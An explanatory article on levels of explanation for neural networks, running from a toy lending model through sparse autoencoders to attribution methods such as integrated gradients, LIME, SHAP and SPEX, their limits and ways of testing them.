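# Explaining one output, a subgroup or the whole model: levels of explanation for large neural networks

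## What local, subgroup and global explanations claim

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that turns a loan application into a credit score, or a prompt into the next word, so an engineer can print every weight and still not know why one applicant scored badly. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain how models produce their outputs, whether they score rows of a table, classify images or, like large language models, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

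In this field, an explanation is a claim that certain units affect a given output over a given set of cases. The units might be columns of a table, words of a prompt or something inside the network. The set of cases determines the level of explanation. A *local explanation* describes why the model gave one particular output. A *subgroup explanation* describes what drives the outputs on a defined set of cases, such as all self-employed applicants or all prompts that ask for medical advice. A *global explanation* does the same for a whole distribution of inputs, ideally everything people use the model on.

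Formally, the levels differ very little. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that closely approximates the network on some region of possible inputs. The region is everything relevant to the task for a global explanation, and a ball of some radius around a single case for a local one. The radius is a choice, and if it isn't stated, readers can't tell which inputs a local explanation covers. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) defines that coverage differently. An applicant's income explains a decision locally if the model would probably decide the same way for anyone else with that income, whatever their age. In the narrowest sense, a local explanation covers only one output and not the outputs for similar inputs.

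A subgroup explanation also needs a definition of the group. *ReasonX* (2026) describes research on groups of similar cases that get the same prediction and share similar explanations, and it lets a user define a group by a condition instead of a list of members. Requiring a shared prediction is too strict for some purposes. For example, someone checking how a lender treats women wants the group to include all the women who applied, whether they were approved or refused.

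### A lending model with a switch

A toy lender shows how far the levels can drift apart. It scores applicants on three inputs: income, which is +1 (high) or −1 (low), savings, also +1 or −1, and employment status. The three are independent, and each splits the applicants evenly. The rule is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{income} & \text{if employed} \\ 4 \times \text{savings} & \text{if self-employed.} \end{cases}$$

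One way to measure what an input does is to replace it by its mean over all applicants and see how far the score moves. For an applicant $x$ and an input $j$, with $f$ as the scoring rule, the effect is

$$e_j(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } j \text{ set to its mean}).$$

An employed applicant with income +1 and savings +1 scores 4. Replacing the applicant's income with the mean income, 0, lowers the score to 0. Replacing savings instead leaves the score at 4. The local explanation is therefore that income contributed all four points.

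The usual summary for a group is the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign. If the signs were included, the high earners' +4 and the low earners' −4 would cancel, and income would seem to have no effect among the employed.

| Applicants | Effect of income | Effect of savings |
|---|---|---|
| One employed applicant (income +1, savings +1) | 4 | 0 |
| All employed applicants | 4 | 0 |
| All self-employed applicants | 0 | 4 |
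| Everyone | 2 | 2 |

The arithmetic in the bottom row is right, but the row doesn't describe any applicant, because for each person one input is worth 4 points and the other is worth nothing. We also can't work out the rule from the bottom row. A different lender that scored everybody at 2 × income + 2 × savings would produce the same 2 and 2, and those figures would be true of each of its applicants.

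Employment status is not in the table because it has no natural mean. Its effect can be measured by switching it, and depends on the other two inputs. For the applicant with income +1 and savings +1, switching to self-employment does not change the score. With savings at −1, the same switch lowers the score from 4 to −4.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies a model with the same structure. Its output is $X_1 + X_2$ when a sixth input is zero or below, and $X_3 + X_4$ otherwise. Amoukou and Brunel look for regions in which each input's importance hardly varies, then assign every case the average importance of each input in its region. In the lending model, those regions would be the employed and the self-employed.

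### Who needs which level

A refused applicant needs a local explanation. If the toy lender refuses a self-employed person with low savings, the global row would imply that raising income would help as much as raising savings, but a higher income would not change that person's score at all. In some places, lenders and other companies are already legally required to explain individual decisions. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the judgment that she is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made in her case, with enough information to understand and challenge it. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in May 2026 that lenders using machine-learning models must still give specific and accurate reasons for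 a refusal, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

Developers mostly want global explanations. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten people who build machine-learning models. All ten used global rankings of inputs in their work, to check that a model relies on sensible inputs, decide what to examine next, or tell colleagues what the model has learned. Common tools build these rankings by averaging the sizes of local scores, as in the bottom row of the table. These scores are often based on Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs.

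Okeson and colleagues warn that that average can hide harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients in a medical model. A fairness auditor checking whether the toy lender applies a different rule to the self-employed would find the answer only in the rows for the two groups.

### Inputs, concepts and internal features

So far, the units of explanation have been the model's inputs, such as table columns, pixels or tokens. Inputs work well for explaining a credit score based on three columns, but poorly for a million-pixel image, because no single pixel means anything to a pathologist.

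One remedy is to explain in terms of concepts that people choose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of concept activation vectors. A researcher picks a concept, such as necrosis (dead tissue), and collects images that show it. The method then finds a direction inside the model that separates those images from others, and measures how strongly moving along that direction affects the model's predictions. The explanation uses terms doctors already use, but the method can only test concepts that someone proposes.

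Internal features remove that limit and bring a different problem. They are directions inside the model that a training procedure finds without being told what to look for, so they arrive without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is where their value lies. When researchers already know the concept they want to detect or promote, simpler methods have often done better. When they do not know which concepts matter, internal features give them a list to search. (Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a table column and for a direction inside a network, which causes endless confusion.)

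### Where internal features live

While weights stay fixed after training, *activations* are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. It computes them in stages called *layers*. Most large language models are transformers, in which each token position carries a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

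$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the tokens' starting representation and everything earlier layers added, so it can be split into contributions. The equations leave out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called the *logit*. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability. When researchers explain why a model produced a certain word, the number they explain is often a logit, like the credit score in the lender example.

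A neuron is a single coordinate in an MLP's hidden layer. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds strongly to several things that look unrelated, and changing it affects all of them. So although neurons are the obvious internal unit to use in an explanation, knowing that a polysemantic neuron was active explains very little.

The leading account of why this happens is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more if the directions may overlap a little. For example, a plane can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, but a full-strength signal along one of them also registers at −0.5 on each of the others. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes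 this interference as the trade-off for the extra capacity. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron's axis would overlap with many feature directions. It remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even where there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

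### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, it should be possible to learn the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this on the activations of a finished model. In the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

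The left-hand equation is the encoder. It turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with perhaps 16,000 entries, and the function ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activation from that list. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, $d_j$, so the rebuilt vector is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j$. The directions are the internal features, $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is on this input, and the full set is the *dictionary*. All the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training, which minimises

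$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries of $f$, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a network this wide could copy its input and reveal nothing. Training usually also holds each column of $W_d$ at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_j$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $f$ any sparser. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation instead of copying its activations.

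The loss only rewards rebuilding $x$ from few active directions. It doesn't measure what the directions mean or how the model later uses the activation, and people or language models add the labels afterwards. The rebuilding is also imperfect. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that such interpretations describe a stand-in for the model and are only as good as that stand-in. They attacked nine pairs of model and dictionary by swapping one word of a sentence for a synonym, and compared the 20 most active internal features before and after. The average overlap fell to between 0.79 and 0.37, where 1 means the same 20 features and 0 means none in common. Part of that drop may reflect real changes in the underlying model, which also changed its predicted next token for 21% of such swaps. Either way, a local explanation of one sentence can fail when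 the sentence is reworded.

### Effects and associations

Replacing an applicant's income by its mean was an *ablation*, which means removing a unit, or setting it to a reference value, to see what changes. Units inside the model can be ablated in the same way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines the common edits. In the notation above, zero-ablation subtracts feature $j$'s whole contribution, turning $x$ into $x - f_j d_j$. Mean-ablation sets the feature's activity to a fixed reference $r_j$, giving $x + (r_j - f_j)\,d_j$. *Steering* adds a chosen amount of the direction, giving $x + \varepsilon d_j$, whether or not the feature was active.

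Zero-ablating a feature that is already off changes nothing, so it can only reveal an effect on cases where the feature is active. Steering can be applied to any case, but it can push the model into states it never reaches by itself. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic steered Claude along a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction until it talked about nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod notes that visible effects like these usually require a higher activation than the feature would normally reach.

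An association is a weaker finding. It means that the unit and the output vary together across the cases observed. Suppose that, unlike in the toy example, applicants with high incomes also tended to have high savings. Among employed applicants, savings would then correlate closely with the score, but replacing the savings value would still not change the score.

Internal features show the same gap. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method had ranked the model's internal features by how their activity correlated with the answer. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. The researchers picked this example after the fact, but their combined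 results across four model-SAE pairs show the same pattern. Where setting a single feature to zero had any effect, a prediction from the model's own gradient (how steeply the output responds to a small change in the activation) got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a prediction from a regression across prompts.

A feature can closely match the direction of the one it is supposed to recover and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a deliberately degraded SAE in which 17 of 22 matched features had no effect when ablated. One of the 17 had a similarity of 0.92 to the feature it was supposed to recover, above the paper's threshold for success, but was never active for that feature.

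An intervention still doesn't establish whether an explanation is local, subgroup or global. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation and steering as tests of whether something matters for a behaviour "on a specified distribution". Ablating income for a thousand employed applicants would give sound causal evidence that income drives the toy lender's scores, but that conclusion would be wrong for half of the lender's customers.

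## Explaining one output by its inputs

To explain one output by its inputs, an analyst chooses the output, decides what it means for an input to be absent, picks a method, and tests the result. The method produces *attributions*, numbers that measure each input's contribution to the output. Most of the literature is about the choice of method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to mathematical assumptions that users rarely see, above all about what an absent input is.

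### The output and the meaning of "absent"

For a classifier, the natural output to explain is the logit of the class it picked. Generated text has no such single number, so researchers have to construct one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's original answer fixed, hides part of the prompt, and measures the probability the model still gives that answer. The choice of input units also matters, because attributions for a prompt's tokens aren't directly comparable with attributions for its sentences.

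Most networks can't run with a gap in the input, so something has to fill it. Write $x_S$ for the inputs the analyst keeps and $\bar S$ for the rest. The usual options are

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed reference, such as the mean income, a black image or a mask token. The marginal version replaces the removed values with those from many other cases and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the values the analyst kept.

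In the toy lender, the marginal and conditional versions agree because its inputs are independent. Real inputs rarely are; Sarpong and Commey mention age, tenure and account balance in credit scoring. Marginal filling can combine an age of 20 with 30 years as a customer, and the model's output for such a person means little because the training data contained no one like that. Conditional filling avoids impossible combinations, but it is hard to estimate, and it can credit an input that the model does not use if that input correlates with one it does. For a lender that must state which inputs its model used, crediting an unused input seems the worse fault. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey report a recommendation to use the marginal version by default.

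### Gradients and integrated gradients

The cheapest attribution multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model without a constant term, gradient times input is each coefficient times its input's value, and the products add up to the output exactly. In a deep network, the method takes one forward and one backward pass. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the method attributes only about 3% of the change to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

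Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. Their method, *integrated gradients*, computes

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the integral is 0.993, the whole change. Integrated gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called *completeness*. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Some other methods, which pass credit backwards through the layers by special rules, can give two such networks different attributions. Each explanation takes only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

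The choice of reference still strongly affects the result. With a black image as the reference, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat get no credit. The method also needs access to the model's gradients and inputs that can vary smoothly, which rules out yes-or-no variables such as employment status. It works on text only because language models first turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the straight line from the reference to the input still passes through points that correspond to no token.

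Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a short list of axioms singles out their method. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since used other sets of axioms to prove that the method is unique within a class of methods. Anyone who rejects those axioms has no reason to accept the method as the only right one.

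### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide random parts of the input, record the model's output for each altered version, and fit a small linear model $g$ to the results. Altered versions close to the original count for more:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

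The sum runs over the altered versions $z$, and $z'$ lists which parts of the input are present in each. $D$ is a distance. The weights of the parts in $g$ are the explanation, and $\Omega$ limits how many of these weights can be non-zero.

LIME works on any model that returns a score, its explanations are short, and the analyst can check how well $g$ fits the outputs it approximates. It can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

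LIME's weak point is how it defines "local". The width $\sigma$ determines how far the neighbourhood reaches, and Amoukou and Brunel point out that it is hard to set, especially with many inputs. They also note that different runs can give different explanations because the random samples differ. The chosen units also limit what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose predictions no list of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

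### Shapley values for the employed applicant

Removing one input at a time goes wrong when inputs can stand in for each other. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each input adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a general standard for attribution under the name SHAP. For $n$ inputs, forming the set $N$,

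$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

The main argument for them is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values add up to the output exactly, give missing inputs nothing, and never reduce an input's credit when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its distance weights give way to

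$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of inputs present, and the penalty $\Omega$ is dropped. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

The toy lender is small enough to work through by hand, here for the employed applicant with income +1, savings +1 and a score of 4. Each row below gives the average score when only some inputs are known, then how much that average changes when one more input is known.

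| Inputs known | Average score | Learning income adds | Learning savings adds | Learning employment adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 | – | −2 |
| Employment | 0 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Income, savings | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| Income, employment | 4 | – | 0 | – |
| Savings, employment | 0 | 4 | – | – |
| All three | 4 | – | – | – |

If only income is known, for example, the applicant is equally likely to be employed, with a score of 4, or self-employed, with an average score of 0, so the average is 2. The formula gives a weight of 1/3 to changes from the row with nothing known, 1/6 to changes from rows with one input known, and 1/3 to changes from rows with two known. So

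$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{4}{3} = 3, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{6} + 0 + 0 = 1, \qquad \phi_{\text{employment}} = 0 + \tfrac{2}{6} - \tfrac{2}{6} + 0 = 0.$$

The values add up to 4, as they should. But savings did not affect this score, because the lender scores employed people on income alone.

Amoukou and Brunel prove more generally that when a model is linear within each of several box-shaped regions and its inputs are independent, a case's Shapley values can depend on the coefficients of regions the case isn't in. In the example, the other region contains the self-employed applicants. Savings comes before employment in half of the orders, and half of all applicants are self-employed, so savings gets $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. An input that no region uses still gets zero. ReLU networks are also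 piecewise linear, though their regions are rarely boxes, and Amoukou and Brunel argue that the problem extends to them.

They also tested these methods on their six-input model, which switches between two rules as the toy lender does. Shapley values identified 41% of the inputs in use for a given case, LIME 53% and a purely global ranking 50%. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the theorem. For this model, an input's exact Shapley value is three-quarters of the input's value if it is in use and a quarter if only the other region uses it, the same three-to-one split as for income and savings. With values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, an input in use should outrank any particular idle one five times out of six. So Shapley values credit idle inputs, but they probably get the ranking wrong less often than the experiment suggests.

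A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something else. Lundberg and Lee define them as a path from the average prediction, when nothing is known about the applicant, to the actual output. Someone who learns only that this applicant has high savings should raise the expected score from 0 to 2, because the applicant might be self-employed. On that reading, the 1 for savings is correct, because it is the average change in the expected score from learning about savings, over all orders in which the inputs could be learned.

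That is a fair defence of the number, but it doesn't justify giving the number to a customer. If the same applicant had low savings, the score would still be 4, but the Shapley values would become 3 for income, −1 for savings and 2 for employment. The customer would naturally conclude that saving more would raise the score, when it would stay at 4.

Changing the comparison group fixes this case. If absent values come only from other employed applicants, income gets 4 and savings gets 0. Amoukou and Brunel's regional method also works within groups, but it has to find those groups first.

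### Long prompts

With $n$ inputs, each either known or unknown, there are $2^n$ rows to fill in. Three inputs need 8 rows, 20 need about a million, and 100 need more than $10^{30}$. Models made of decision trees have an exact shortcut, but a language model has to run once for every row. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends using Shapley values with a fixed reference to explain language models on financial text, lists this amount of computation as a notable limitation.

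The usual solution is to test a sample of the possible sets of inputs. Kernel SHAP draws mostly very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single input is easiest to see. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes using it to divide credit between the words of a question and the parts of an image. Gradient methods don't need to test these sets, but the more elaborate ones still take a lot of time and memory. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, took 520 seconds and 47 GB of memory in a test with 1,024-token prompts on a 14-billion-parameter model. An approximation took 275 seconds and 30 GB, and its score on one quality measure fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

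Sampling does not solve another problem, which is that words work together. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues found that methods with one number per word gave positive credit to "never" and to "fails" separately and missed the double negative. Methods that score combinations existed, but handled only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000. It approximates the output as a sum of a few interactions:

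$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} \hat F(k).$$

Here $m$ marks which inputs are present, each $k$ marks a group of inputs, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the members of the group that are present. Removing one member therefore flips the sign of that group's term. SPEX assumes that few groups matter and that most of those are small. It picks its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels, and decodes the important groups from the model's responses.

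For a prompt with 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, a pattern that decision trees learn easily. So they fit trees to the model's responses and read the interactions off the trees. Across four datasets, with up to 512 inputs per case, these interactions predicted the model's output on new masks about 15–25% better than a regression with one weight per input. Running time fell less than the number of calls, by a factor of roughly three to five on the two tasks they timed.

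Those accuracy figures come from random masks, which delete about half of the prompt on average. An explanation can predict the model's output on such fragments but be less accurate for small edits to a normal prompt. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets, and that the human annotations they compared it with list only individual relevant words, so they can't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

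A test with ordinary edits is more persuasive. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still got the question wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX had identified a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words brought the error rate close to zero. Replacing four words disturbs a prompt more than replacing two, so a fairer comparison would also have replaced four other words.

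### What an attribution can't settle

People often read a positive attribution as advice: raise this input and the output will go up. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference has no general basis for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linear here means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit for its own function.)

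A model with one input shows why. Suppose the reference is $x' = 0$ and the actual input is $x = 1$. One model outputs $x$. Another climbs to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases, but raising $x$ a little from 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. A test that reads only the attribution therefore satisfies

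$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

in the worst case over models, which is no better than guessing. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, and specificity the chance of not reporting one that isn't.

The proof needs inputs that take many values, so it doesn't directly cover tokens that are only present or absent. It is also about the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They raised and lowered single inputs to see how the model responded, then tried to predict the response from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing on images. These networks were small,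 but it's hard to see why larger ones would be easier to predict.

In a different impossibility result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per input can't represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, while one number per group can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, for example by changing a watermark on an X-ray many times and recording the outputs to see whether the model reacts to it. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. Running that many evaluations is practical for a small image classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

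### Testing an attribution

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. Methods can disagree because they calculate different things, even when neither is faulty. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". Before treating a disagreement as evidence of error, the analyst should check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, define an "absent" input the same way and use enough samples.

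*Deletion tests* check an attribution against the model's behaviour. The analyst removes inputs in order of their attributions, highest first, and the output should fall faster than it does when the order is random. A reversed version adds the top inputs to an empty input, and the output should rise quickly. Both results depend on what replaces the missing inputs, and the output may fall simply because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked inputs throughout the training data and train a new model, but this takes a lot of computation and no longer tests the original model.

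The deletion test can also miss errors that don't change the ranking of inputs. The toy lender's Shapley values pass the test because income ranks first and replacing it lowers the score from 4 to 0. The misplaced point for savings goes undetected because it doesn't affect the order. Comparing sizes would catch the error, since the attribution predicts that removing savings alone should lower the score by 1 point, but the score stays the same.

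*Weight-randomisation tests* replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the attribution. If the attribution barely changes, it can't have been showing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular way to make sharp heatmaps from images, failed this test, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. A method can pass and still describe the weights' effect wrongly, because the test only checks whether its attributions depend on the weights.

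In a stronger test, researchers add a telltale word to some training examples, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. This test works for shortcuts like the added word but may be less informative about subtler ones.

None of these tests protects an auditor from a dishonest model owner. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP in which a model discriminates on realistic cases but not on the odd, half-filled cases that both methods generate, so the explanations show no sign of discrimination. An auditor who suspects this should change one input at a time in real applications, keeping each altered application plausible.

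### Asking the model for its reasons

An analyst can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, which takes far less work than any of these methods. Kang and colleagues note that the reply is also model output, with the same weaknesses as the answer it is supposed to explain. Written reasons can leave out an input that affected the answer, as happened with patients' race in one clinical experiment. They can still suggest what to test. If a model writes that it refused an applicant because of low income, the analyst can raise the income in the input, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

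## Measuring an input's influence across a whole dataset

A developer who wants to know which inputs matter across all applicants can average local attributions, or test the model's predictions directly by scrambling or withholding an input. These methods measure different things and often rank the same inputs differently.

### Averaging local attributions

Write $\phi_j(x_i)$ for the attribution of input $j$ in case $i$, out of $N$ cases. The two simplest summaries are

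$$\text{signed}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_j(x_i), \qquad \text{absolute}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

The signed average shows whether an input raises or lowers the output on balance. Over a whole dataset it is often useless, because opposite signs cancel, as they did for the toy lender's ablation effects. Income's local Shapley value is +3 or −3 for the employed and +1 or −1 for the self-employed, so its average is zero, as are those of savings and employment. Some cancelling is unavoidable, because one case's Shapley values add up to the gap between its output and the average output. Those gaps average zero over the dataset, so the signed averages of all the inputs must add up to zero. Signed averages are more informative within a group. Among employed high earners, for example, income's average is +3.

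Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancelling and gives 2 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for employment. But it can't distinguish an input that matters slightly for everyone from one that matters a lot for a few people.

In 2020, Okeson and colleagues compared the average absolute Shapley value with three other summaries of the same Shapley values. One of their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by absolute average, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. Yet capital gains were among the three largest attributions for only 20% of people, while working hours were for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by absolute average but second by range (the largest attribution minus the smallest), because a few people had extreme losses. The last summary, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles,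 excludes such outliers and picks out inputs that matter to a sizeable group.

Okeson and colleagues then showed all four rankings to seven developers, who became less sure of what the model had learned. The researchers had hoped for this, since the usual single ranking had made the developers overconfident. One developer, working with a medical model, noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably a data error. The developers complained most often that comparing rankings takes too long. The study was too small to show whether people who see four rankings end up with better models.

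Developers also use absolute averages to decide which inputs to drop, but an input with a low score can still affect the output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function of two inputs for data points that all lie on a ring. The first input's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly depends on that input. The Shapley calculation replaces removed inputs with values from other cases, which creates points off the ring, and the function's values at those points cancel the first input's effect. The researchers needed an optimisation program to find this function, so such functions may be rare in practice.

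To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the Shapley values. They prove that an input with an average of zero on the shuffled data can't affect the output for any combination of the values in the data, and that a small average limits the damage from dropping it. Many of those combinations never occur, though, so a high average may come from them.

### Scrambling an input

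*Permutation importance* shuffles a single column and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the loss (a measure of error), $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column and $X_{-j}$ is all the other inputs. It measures how much this model's accuracy depends on having the right value of input $j$. The analyst needs correct answers, which attributions don't require, but doesn't have to retrain the model or look inside it.

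The weakness of shuffling is that it breaks the links between inputs, as marginal filling does. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between inputs distorts rankings of their influence, using a simulation with ten inputs and a known linear rule. Five of the inputs had equal coefficients, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Rankings computed from small neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on 2,000 cases placed the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient 20% larger. When all the inputs were independent, the ranking was correct.

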